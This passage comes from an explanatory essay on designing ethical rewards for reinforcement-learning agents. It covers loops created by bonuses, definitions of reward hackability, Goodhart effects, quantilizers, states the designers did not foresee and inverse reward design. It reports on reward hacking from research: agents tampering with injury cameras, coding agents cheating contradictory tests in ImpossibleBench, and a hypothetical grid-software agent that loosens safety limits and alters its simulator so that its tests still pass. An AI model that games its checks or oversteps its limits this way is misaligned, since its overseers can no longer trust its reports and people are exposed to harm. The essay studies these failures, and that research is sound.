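- for one round of the loop, 0.7 − 0.7 × 1 = 0;
- for never using the bin, 0.

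The loop no longer pays, but neither does using the bin. The result is the same as if the designers had deleted the praise.

Ng and colleagues designed the method for hints about how to do a task, so this is not a fault in it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such hints makes the same updates as one without them that starts from different initial estimates. A shaped bonus for the bin therefore amounts to a first guess that using the bin is a good idea, and experience will correct it. But designers who include praise in an ethical reward want it to change which policy is best. By the result of Ng and colleagues, any bonus that can do this in some environment cannot be potential-based, so it lacks the protection against loops that potential-based shaping provides.

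### Means and ends

People value using the bin mainly because it keeps the street clean. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines what happens when a reward gives credit to a means like this. Its main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, which it can leave with only a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches a stepping stone, where it loses one point, and then the goal, where it gains M points, before returning to the common state.

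An agent that always moves on earns an average of ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) per step. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.19. Suppose the designers write +1 instead of −1 for the stepping stone because it leads to the goal. Moving on then earns 0.21 per step under the written reward, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1. The agent therefore stays there and gets −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible average.

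According to the paper, two features make an environment sensitive to this error. The agent cannot visit the valuable states often, and it can often visit states that lead to them but are worth little in themselves. The published civility game lacks the second feature, since the agent can put its garbage in the bin only once. The variant has it, although the ethical reward is the same in both. Designers therefore cannot tell from the bonus alone whether it is safe.

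The paper describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, patients practise resisting a compulsion, at first perhaps for a minute and later for longer. If the AI therapist is rewarded for each short success, it earns nothing more once the patient is cured, so its best policy may be to repeat the first exercise forever. According to the paper, a good provider would notice and correct this, but the AI therapist might then settle on some other intermediate step.

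Designers could reward a clean street directly, but the published formulas make this awkward because the evaluation function takes only an action as input. Even if the function could reward states, giving a point for every step on which the street is clean, and stopping the count when the agent reaches work, would give the agent the same reason to stay in the street as the mistaken bonus for waiting.

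### Harm under another label

In the loop, the agent repeats an act that has a good label. It can also avoid an act with a bad label and cause the same harm in another way. The norm in the civility game prohibits only the action labelled "hit". Suppose the agent can also drop the garbage just in front of its neighbour, who trips over it on the next step. This counts as throwing the garbage aside, which is permitted, because nobody was standing there when it landed. As long as there is a bin, an ethical policy uses it and the neighbour is safe. On a street without a bin, all policies that avoid "hit" have the same ethical value, so the ethical-optimal policy is the fastest of them. That policy drops the garbage in the neighbour's path if that is the quickest place to drop it.

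*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of reward hacking, in which an agent obtains reward in an effective but unintended way, into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, and designers have to change what they reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, and designers have to repair the environment. The litter-and-bin loop is closer to the first group. Tripping the neighbour could belong to either, since the designers could widen the norm or redefine the action "hit" to cover anything that hurts somebody.

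Under the wider definition, the state has to record whether somebody got hurt. An agent may then be able to tamper with the record, for instance by blocking the camera that detects injuries. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a reward could in principle prohibit all such tampering, as long as the state captures its effects. In practice, the designers would need a description of the world detailed enough to distinguish an empty street from a blocked camera.

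### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimise a written reward in place of the true one. They call the two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the written reward while lowering the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the written reward never lowers the true one.

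Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The numbers are the rewards for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

| True reward | Written reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the attic alone beats the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the attic and bedroom together beat the kitchen |

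Designers can safely leave out some details only if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail they include. Small changes in the numbers can determine whether this condition holds.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds when considering only policies close to the optimum, or only policies that involve very little chance. For any finite set of policies, however, some unhackable reward differs from the true one and still distinguishes between policies.

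Random choice between policies causes trouble in the published civility game. An agent that follows the Ethical policy on nine journeys out of ten and the Unethical policy on the tenth has an ethical value of 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.166. The Regimented policy, which never hits anybody, has 0.12. The written reward therefore ranks an agent that sometimes ignores its neighbour's safety above one that sometimes leaves litter, until the share of dangerous journeys reaches about one in six. Most people on the street would presumably rank the two the other way round, and if so, the written reward is hackable.

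This is consistent with the embedding theorem, which concerns only optimal policies. The Ethical policy is still the best one in the published game, and two rewards can have the same optimal policy but rank many other policies differently. This difference matters for a learner that falls short of the optimum, because a rising ethical reward does not show that the agent is getting safer.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts excellent behaviour with a low written reward as a problem, although an agent is unlikely to come across such behaviour. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only written rewards that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, some known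 way of behaving. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse, by the true reward, than the reference policy.

This definition fits the question about certified policies better because it concerns the optimum. If the reference agent puts its garbage in the bin and goes to work, the optimal policy in the published game is just as good. In the variant, people would much prefer the reference agent to the one in the loop. The designers could apply this test if they had a reference policy they trusted and a way to compare it with the optimal policy.

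### The geometry of a Goodhart effect

Karwowski and colleagues explain why the true reward often rises and then falls. They represent each policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of state and action. Each coordinate is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's value depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The points of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

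A steadily improving agent moves in the direction of the written reward. If the angle between the written and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, it also gains true reward at first. When it reaches a face of the solid, it cannot go further in that direction and has to slide along the face, which may lead it away from the true reward.

While there is still garbage to pick up, using the bin more means leaving less litter. Once all the garbage is in the bin, the agent can keep using it only by repeatedly taking garbage out and putting it back.

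To find out how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments of four types, including grid worlds and random MDPs with up to 512 states. For each one, they drew two rewards at random and blended them in ten steps to get written rewards at various distances from the true one. They then optimised each written reward increasingly strongly. True reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. The drop was less severe for agents that discount the future heavily, as one would expect from the loop.

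About a fifth is a high rate for an unintended error, but the figure applies to random rewards, and designers do not write ethical rewards at random. A careful designer's reward may be much closer to the intended standard, and the effect is rarer when the angle between the two is small. However, an agent with an ethical embedding always optimises fully, and the effect is most likely at the optimum.

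### Experiments on reward exploitation

Early evidence came mostly from single cases, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the course. Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments in 2022, deliberately writing flawed rewards for several environments. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some runs the true reward collapsed suddenly while the written reward kept rising, so designers who watched only the written reward would have seen steady progress.

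In a larger study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes from five learning algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Automatic detectors looked for six kinds of hacking, including tampering with the reward and optimising a proxy. In controlled experiments, they varied how often the agent received a reward and how well the reward matched the true objective. These properties had a large effect on how often hacking occurred (1.24 standard deviations). At best, their countermeasures reduced hacking by 54.6%. They expect less success in practice, where false alarms cost money and agents adapt to the detectors.

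Most such experiments use task rewards, and evidence about ethical behaviour is often indirect. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind. Pan and colleagues found in 2023 that agents trained to maximise reward in text-based games often reached their goals through unethical acts. Because these agents had no effective ethical reward, the result does not show how agents would exploit one.

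ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al., 2025) comes closer to testing the difference between a label and what it stands for. It gives coding agents a specification and tests that contradict it. An agent can pass all the tests only by violating the specification, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. An ethical version might give an agent a written measure of kindness that it could satisfy only by being unkind. The study of the survival game Craftax used a hand-written ethical rule, but it measured how often agents broke the rule, so an agent that followed the rule while defeating its purpose would have counted as a success.

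### How much a safe objective has to specify

Every loophole described so far has a repair. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, however, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), who also wrote the paper on means and ends, doubt that designers can eventually find every loophole when the agent is very capable. They study objectives that score an agent only on the outcome it brings about, and calculate how much information such an objective must contain to be safe.

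Marklund and colleagues compare a robot that behaves randomly with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective. The first falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second rearranges the world to suit its objective, and very few such worlds are good for people. The designers want a result at least as good as some threshold between these two outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues call anything below it catastrophic.

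Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the written objective must contain about the true one. It is the product of two factors:

- The first grows as good outcomes become rarer, and measures roughly how much the designers must say to single out one good outcome.
- The second is 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

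The second factor arises because the outcome the designers single out may turn out to be impossible, so they need a long list of alternatives. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, the value of pursuing a random objective is close to 0.01, and p is one in a million, then the first factor is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues think realistic figures are far higher. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they estimate that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designers might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

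The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who knows that it is bad to hit a neighbour with a bottle can guess that it is also bad to hit them with a can. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the second factor may stay just as large, but they leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

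It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to ethical rewards. Marklund and colleagues contrast their outcome-based objectives with "deontological" ones, which evaluate actions directly, as a norm against hitting does. Yet an agent with an ethical reward plans to maximize the sum of its bonuses and penalties over time. This planning leads to the litter-and-bin loop, even though the bonus is given for an act. The norm against hitting also depends partly on an outcome, since whether the garbage "hit" somebody depends on how the throw turns out.

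In their example of a catastrophe, an agent manages the software of a power grid. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent relaxes the limits, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Both measures improve, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. With the old limits and the original simulator, few outages would have been a good sign.

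### Penalties without bonuses

Designers could avoid loops by dropping the evaluative component, which rewards praiseworthy actions. The normative value cannot rise above zero, and ordinary decent behaviour often reaches that limit, but the evaluative value can grow much larger. At a discount factor of 0.7, an agent that received a bonus of 1 on every step would collect a discounted total of 3.33, while the Ethical policy in the published game collects 0.24. This gap gives the agent an incentive to find unusual ways of earning praise.

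This is a good argument for caution with bonuses, but without them the agent leaves litter again, as it did when the designers forgot the praise for the bin. As a compromise, the designers can give each bonus only once per journey. The state then has to record whether the agent has received the bonus, and an agent that finds a second piece of garbage gets no praise for picking it up.

Penalties also have loopholes. The harm under another label involves no bonus. Under the published formula, an agent violates an obligation only if the required act is available in the current state. Suppose a care robot is obliged to help people who have fallen but can help only when it is in the same room. It can avoid every penalty by staying out of rooms where people tend to fall. If the obligation slows down its other work, the ethical-optimal policy will do this unless a bonus or another norm prevents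 it.

### Stopping before the optimum

If strong optimisation causes the problem, designers can optimise less. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop. The designers first estimate the largest possible angle θ between the written and the true reward. During training, they compare how much written reward the agent gains with how far its policy moves in the space of policies. They stop as soon as

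gain in written reward / distance moved < sin θ × size of the written reward

A low ratio means that the agent is moving along a face, so some reward within the angle θ could be falling. In the experiments, the rule prevented the Goodhart effect in every case, but it also stopped many agents that could safely have continued. On average they lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

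The rule needs a correct value for θ. If the true angle is larger than the value used, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle using expert judgement, so somebody has to evaluate the agent's behaviour by the intended standard. A designer who has thought only of ordinary journeys would estimate a small angle for civility, and that estimate would be wrong in the variant.

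Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a theorem they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, even if the written objective contains very little information, there is some objective and some level of optimisation at which the agent does better than harmless random behaviour. With too much optimisation, the agent causes a catastrophe. The theorem gives no procedure for finding a good level.

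For an ethical embedding, stopping early has the further drawback that the theorem no longer applies to the agent. Designers could instead limit the ethical weight. Any weight between 7 and 31.3 works in the variant, but designers would have to know about the loop to know the upper limit, and if they knew about the loop, they could remove it.

### Quantilizers

Skalse and colleagues list quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, among the alternatives to maximising a reward. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the ways people would handle a situation. It ranks these actions by the written reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 10%.

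This limits strange behaviour, because the selection can make any behaviour at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose one person in a thousand would empty the bin to refill it. These people have the highest ethical reward, so they are all in the top tenth, and the quantilizer copies them 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser would always copy them. If at least a tenth of all people put their garbage in the bin, the quantilizer does the same the other 99% of the time.

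A quantilizer works even if nobody foresees the loop, which is an advantage over adding norms. But its guarantee is weaker than the one Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want, which is that norms hold without exception. A quantilizer ensures only that rare wrongs stay fairly rare. If 2% of people cause harm in a way that the written reward does not penalise, a quantilizer with q = 10% may do the same up to 20% of the time.

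Designers also need a source for the base distribution. If they use observations of people, they depend on a source that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately avoided because human habits need not be ethical. For example, if everyone observed on a street drops litter, an agent that chooses from the best tenth of their behaviour will drop litter too.

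## States the designers did not foresee

In the litter-and-bin loop, the agent behaved strangely in situations its designers had modelled. An agent can also meet a situation the model leaves out. Neither theorem applies there, because each compares only the policies available in one finite model.

Proofs about physical systems generally have this form. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post, gives the example of Newtonian physics. Nobody can formally verify that Newtonian physics is correct, but engineers might verify that if it is correct, a car will not crash in a certain situation. The ethical theorems contain a similar "if", and it can turn out false in three ways:

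- The model lacks a state. A robot that learned on dry streets comes to a flooded one.
- Two situations that differ morally share one state. The robot's sensors report "garbage" for a torn bag of rubbish and also for a bag of shopping that somebody has put down for a moment.
- The transition probabilities are different in use. Pedestrians in the model always keep walking, but real ones sometimes stop or turn round.

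### A car that avoids two hazards

The simulated car from the 2023 paper illustrates the effect of a missing state. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues placed the car on a small grid of streets. A state consists of the positions of the car and two pedestrians. At each step the car moves up, left or right at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells. It gets 14 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point on each step that doesn't get it there. It loses 10 points of safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 points of comfort for driving over a bumpy area. Safety ranks above comfort, and comfort ranks above achievement, which is the car's own task of reaching its destination.

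The convex hull contains 14 policies, and the paper gives values for two of them.

| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Ethical | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The fastest policy apparently crosses two bumpy areas on each journey and hits three pedestrians in every four journeys. The ethical policy avoids the bumps and the pedestrians but takes longer. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, reuse this car and credit it to the journal version by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. They also find 14 policies, using a different algorithm.

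In 2023 the embedding returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. The combined reward therefore deducts 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for crossing a bumpy area, although safety ranks above comfort. This is harmless in the model, where the ethical policy scores 6 and the fastest one scores 10 − 15 − 4.125, or about −9.1.

In a state the designers did not foresee, the car skids on ice and cannot stop. If it goes straight, it hits a pedestrian, and if it steers left, it crosses a bumpy area. Both routes take equally long. An agent that maximises the combined reward hits the pedestrian, because it loses two fewer points that way. It would do so even if hitting the pedestrian delayed it by a step.

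The 2023 paper is not quite consistent about the order of its numbers. It defines the order as achievement, comfort, safety, which makes −20 the comfort value and −7.5 the safety value, but one sentence describes them the other way round. The defined order fits the game better, since bumps are fixed and give a round number, while pedestrians move at random and give an average. If the weights were swapped, the car would cross the bumps, but only by luck, because the calculation that produced the weights does not include this choice.

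A real agent's behaviour on the ice also depends on how it was built. A Q-learning agent that stopped learning before it met ice has no useful estimates for this state, so its action depends on the initial values the programmer set. A neural network returns estimates for any input, but here they may be arbitrary. An agent that keeps learning from the combined reward, or uses it to plan ahead, reliably hits the pedestrian.

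### Why the weights lost the ranking

The linear programme looks for weights that make the ethical policy's combined value as small as possible. It has three constraints: every weight is positive, the weight for achievement is 1, and the ethical policy scores higher than every other policy on the convex hull. For the car, the quantity to minimise is

1 × 6 + (comfort weight) × 0 + (safety weight) × 0 = 6

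This is 6 for every admissible choice of weights, so all of them are equally good solutions and the program may return any. A safety weight of 100 would also have been admissible, since a higher penalty only lowers the scores of policies that incur it. The constraints do not require hitting a pedestrian to be penalised more than crossing a bump either, because they only require the ethical policy to score highest, and that policy avoids both hazards.

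Besides ties, another cause is that the linear programme minimises the total of the weights. In the paper's example with four actions, weights of 4 for safety, 3 for comfort and 1 for achievement follow the ranking, but much smaller weights also make a₃ the best action.

| Action | Comfort | Achievement | Safety | Total with weights 3, 1, 4 | Total with weights 0.01, 1, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
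| a₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | 15 | 3.93 |
| a₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 33 | −1.03 |
| a₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 47 | 4.00 |
| a₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 3.29 |

With the small weights, a point of safety is worth about an eighth of a point of achievement. Suppose the agent later discovers a fifth action with 4 points of comfort, 5 of achievement and none of safety. Its total is 17 with the old weights and 5.04 with the small ones. An agent with the small weights would choose this action, giving up eight points of safety, its most important value, for two more points of achievement in its own task.

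### Adding the missing state

The designers only have to add the icy state and run the algorithm again, because the theorem holds for every finite MDP. In the larger model, the highest-ranked policy crosses the bumps when the vehicle skids, and it must score higher than a policy that hits the pedestrian instead. The safety weight must therefore be higher than the comfort weight, in line with the ranking.

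The linear programme needs a small repair first. Suppose the car skids on one journey in a hundred, at a place that every route passes. The ethical policy then loses an average of 0.1 points of comfort, and the quantity to minimise becomes

6 − 0.1 × (comfort weight)

Raising the comfort weight and the safety weight together can lower the quantity the programme minimises without limit, so it has no minimum. Designers can avoid this problem by minimising the sum of the weights instead. The theorem is unaffected because it only states that suitable weights exist.

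Adding ice to the model requires someone to know about the ice before the car reaches it, and to know how a car moves on ice well enough to write down the transition probabilities. The designers then have to recompute the convex hull and retrain the car. The new guarantee applies to a larger finite model, which will also have missing states.

The designers could do better without foreseeing any particular state. Since every admissible choice of weights gives 6, they could make the safety weight a hundred times the comfort weight without worsening the car's behaviour in the model. On the ice, the car would then hit a pedestrian only if doing so avoided more than a hundred bumpy areas. No finite weight preserves the ranking in every conceivable state, but a factor of a hundred is enough for most roads. However, any error in the safety reward also becomes a hundred times as important relative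 to comfort.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, avoid weights. They write that weighted sums lose the order of priority among safety, efficiency and comfort in driving, and often lead to policies that violate safety constraints. Their agent ranks its objectives and compares actions on each in turn, using the whole range of likely results instead of an average. Such a car would cross the bumps if it correctly predicted that going straight on would hit somebody, but it would still need a safety reward that is correct on ice.

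### When one state covers two situations

Changing the reward weights cannot help when the model represents morally different situations as the same state. For example, if a bag of shopping and a bag of rubbish produce the same state, the agent must treat them alike, whatever the reward.

Suppose that one bag in twenty in the Public Civility Game contains somebody's shopping, and that people would rate throwing it away at −1. Putting a bag in the bin then deserves an average of 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, instead of 1. That average is still high, so the agent puts every bag in the bin, including those that contain shopping.

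If people also consider it forbidden to destroy belongings, no policy that uses the bin is ethical by the intended standard. But the model has no state to which the designers could attach this norm, so a check of the existence condition would still find an ethical policy in the model.

The car's states contain only positions, so they don't distinguish a police officer raising a hand to stop traffic from somebody waiting in the same place for a friend. The designers can split such states once they notice the difference, provided the car has a sensor that can detect it.

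Merged states, in which an agent represents two different situations as the same one, are harder to discover than missing states. An agent's sensors may return unusual readings when it first meets a flooded street, but they return ordinary ones when it mistakes a bag of shopping for garbage.

### When the world moves differently

Because the ethical car has a safety value of zero, it hits nobody on any journey that is possible in the model. This holds even if the model is wrong about how likely those journeys are. For example, pedestrians in the model choose between two crosswalks with equal probability. If real pedestrians choose the left crosswalk nine times out of ten, the car still hits nobody under the same policy, because every sequence of moves was possible in the model.

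Only events with zero probability in the model can cause violations. In the model, pedestrians always walk counter-clockwise, and they pause only at one spot away from the crosswalks. Suppose the chance of such an event is at most 0.001 at each step in reality. The ethical journey seems to take nine moves, eight at −1 point and one worth 14, so an event of this kind would occur on at most about 0.9% of journeys, and many of these events would do no harm. On a journey of 1,000 moves with a 0.001 chance at each step, at least one such event is more likely than not.

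An agent that keeps learning after its release is less robust, because the old weights may be too small for its new surroundings. Suppose a shortcut saves a car one step, worth one point, but risks hitting a pedestrian. With a penalty of 5.5 for hitting someone, the car gains on average from taking the shortcut whenever the risk is below about 18%. On a quiet street at night, the risk may be only 10%. The shortcut then gains one point and loses 0.55 on average, so the car will learn to take it and will hit somebody on about one in ten such journeys. If the original model had contained a shortcut like this that was otherwise harmless, the linear programme would have had to raise the safety weight.

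### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers can add only the states they imagine. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method intended for cases where they miss some. The method treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as its definition, and interprets that evidence in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

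In one example, an engineer, Alice, expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava. Alice wrote no penalty for lava, but that is little evidence that she considers it harmless, because a penalty would have made no difference in the environment where she tested the robot.

The model describes each reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of grass on a path. Its central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

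P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible true reward, multiplies it by this expression, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two possible true rewards differ only about lava, V is the same under both for every reward Alice could have written, so her choice does not change their relative probability and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

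An exact calculation would have to solve a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. In one, the robot treats the trained behaviour as β demonstrations by Alice and infers her aims from them.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot assigns a 10% probability to lava carrying a 10-point penalty and a 90% probability to lava being harmless. If a path through the lava otherwise gains two points over going round, its average value is 2 − 1 = 1, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible true rewards and choose the path with the highest worst-case score. The path through the lava scores 2 − 10 = −8 in the worst case, so the robot goes round.

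"Inverse Reward Design" reports experiments in small grid worlds called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had a separate sensor reading for each type of terrain. In the more realistic versions, it received 50 numbers for each cell and had no separate reading for lava. The designer's reward in these versions came either from a formula fitted to 1,000 samples of each familiar terrain or from a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target.

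The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. Robots that followed the reward exactly as written touched lava more often than robots that inferred what Alice wanted. Both did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. This is the problem of merged states again, since a robot has little reason to be cautious about a cell that looks like its goal.

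Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their method. The true reward must be close to one of the weighted sums of features that the robot considers, which is unlikely if, for example, the features are the colours of the terrain. The model assumes that a designer's mistakes are independent, although people often make the same mistake repeatedly. A robot that avoids everything new will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

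The central assumption of inverse reward design, that written rewards produce good behaviour in training, can also do harm. Suppose the designers of the civility game forget both parts of the ethical reward, and the learner hits its neighbour during training. The method then treats the hitting as evidence that the designers don't mind it. Inverse reward design helps with norms that made no difference in training, but if a missing norm did make a difference there, the method treats the omission as intentional.

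The method also does not solve the car's problem on the ice. In training, the car avoids both hazards under a wide range of weights, so the written weights contain little evidence about which hazard is worse. The designers knew which was worse, because they gave the algorithm the ranking, and it would be simpler to give the car the ranking as well.

Two later papers extend the method. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the requirement that the true reward be a weighted sum, as long as the robot can start with a prior and approximately update it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as separate pieces of evidence about the true reward. This made the work easier for designers and led to better behaviour. Designers can, for example, write one reward for clear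 weather and another for snow, but they must still foresee that the robot might encounter snow.

### Stopping and asking

A simpler precaution is for the agent to stop when it does not know what to do. One version of inverse reward design does this by setting the value of the starting position to zero under every possible reward, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the alternatives are very uncertain. In the tests, robots did better when their typical behaviour in training was given the value of zero instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this worked because the test maps usually contained a path much like those in training.

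Stopping is a good default for a robot on a pavement, but a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that drives on, and a car on ice may be unable to stop.

The task reward can also work against ethical behaviour. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a vehicle whose only road is permanently blocked. If the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision, the vehicle may learn to crash into the obstacle. The car of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues loses one point for each step it waits and 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian. If somebody faints on a crosswalk and blocks the only route for six steps or more, the car gets a higher score by driving on than by waiting.

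A car with a fixed policy of waiting for a pedestrian on the crosswalk will keep waiting, because its state doesn't record time and so looks the same at every step, but a car that is still learning can discover that waiting no longer earns the most reward. Designers who want a reliable stop therefore have to place the rule outside the reward, for example by blocking every other action. Engineers can also use formal models, as recommended in the paper on model checking, to verify a reward function before training starts.

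An agent can also ask a person. The robot that finds a bag on the pavement could ask whether it belongs to anyone, which takes a few seconds and would save the shopping. Rakow and colleagues distinguish two forms of this: delegating a decision to somebody, such as a driver, and handing over the controls. Both take too long when a car is skidding. A passenger who has been reading for an hour may also drive worse than the car at that moment.

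Both precautions also require the agent to recognise an unfamiliar situation. An agent that reacts to every unfamiliar detail will stop constantly, since no two streets or crowds are exactly alike, but one that reacts only to large differences will miss small ones that matter, such as a raised hand. Either agent will miss an unfamiliar situation that its state representation merges with a familiar one.

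### Keeping the agent where the model holds

Designers can limit the conditions in which they use an agent instead of preparing it for every situation. Engineers already do this with automated vehicles, and call the permitted conditions, such as motorways in daylight, an operational design domain. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from gaps in the designers' knowledge, even when a system works as intended.

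Limiting the agent to an operating domain suits the ethical theorems well, because they hold if the world matches the model and the domain is meant to keep the agent where it does. If the designers exclude freezing weather, the missing icy state matters much less. Rakow and colleagues would add handover rules to such a domain, and AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) lists road type, weather and the passenger as part of the context for those rules.

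Rakow and colleagues would search systematically for conflicts, then discuss them with the people affected. A program starts from deliberately cautious assumptions about what people value and searches a simplified model of how the vehicle interacts with others. The designers correct the model after each discussion and repeat the search.

Such a search can find situations that nobody had thought of, as long as they are combinations of things in the model. If the model includes ice, pedestrians and bumps, the search can find that all three may occur together. If the model leaves out ice, the search cannot find any situation that involves it.

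The boundary also has to depend on conditions that the vehicle can detect in advance. A car can stay parked when the temperature is below freezing, but it cannot avoid every street where somebody might faint. This matters little in some narrow domains, such as a fenced depot with no pedestrians. A robot that clears garbage from public streets cannot be confined to such a domain, because it has to work where strangers leave bags and change direction unexpectedly.

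Rakow and colleagues accept that designers cannot foresee every conflict. They propose that vehicles record their actions after release, so that people can report behaviour they object to and developers can trace the cause. According to AIhub, the boundaries of a domain can then change as vehicles learn from conflicts on the road. Whenever a domain expands to include new conditions, the designers need a new model and a new embedding, because the old proof does not cover them.

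## Whether learned or reasoned ethical standards avoid the problem

Instead of following a hand-written ethical reward, an agent could learn a standard from people, derive its duties from reasons they teach it, or acquire the habits of people who behave well. Each alternative prevents some errors but depends on new assumptions.

### Watching what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. If a resident in the Public Civility Game always carries garbage to the bin, even though this takes longer, a program can infer that the resident values a clean street. The method could reduce omissions because nobody has to remember to write a norm against litter.

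Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues decided against learning ethical standards from behaviour. Behaviour shows people's habits, which need not be ethical, and it can miss norms that bind them. If most drivers exceed the speed limit on an empty road, a car that learns from them will speed too. Drivers also have to make way for ambulances, but the car cannot learn this if no ambulance appears in the recordings.

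Behaviour is also ambiguous because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward that is always zero explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. In one of their tests, drivers choose routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's, and correlations between values make it harder to learn what a driver cares about. If the fastest road is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it gives little evidence of whether speed or comfort matters more to them.

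Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a stronger result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Since people are not fully rational, an observer has to infer both a reward R and a planner p, which stands for how the person turns a reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the policy that results, π = p(R). Suppose a resident walks past litter every day. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

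- The resident plans well and prefers walking past litter.
- The resident plans as badly as possible and hates walking past litter.
- The resident acts without regard to any reward and has no preference.

Explanations like these exist for any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones, which are about as simple as any explanation that fits. More recordings do not rule them out either. The observer has to assume something about when people act rationally, and this assumption can be an ethical judgement. For example, to treat the resident's behaviour as laziness rather than a preference, the observer needs a view of what the resident would endorse on reflection.

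### Adding questions to demonstrations

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations with questions. Several experts each demonstrate a task in their own way, and inverse reinforcement learning produces one reward per expert. A person then compares pairs of the agent's runs, and the answers determine how much weight each expert's reward receives. The program chooses the pairs whose comparison should rule out the most remaining weights.

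To learn from the answers, it needs a model of how people compare things. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers run A to run B is

exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

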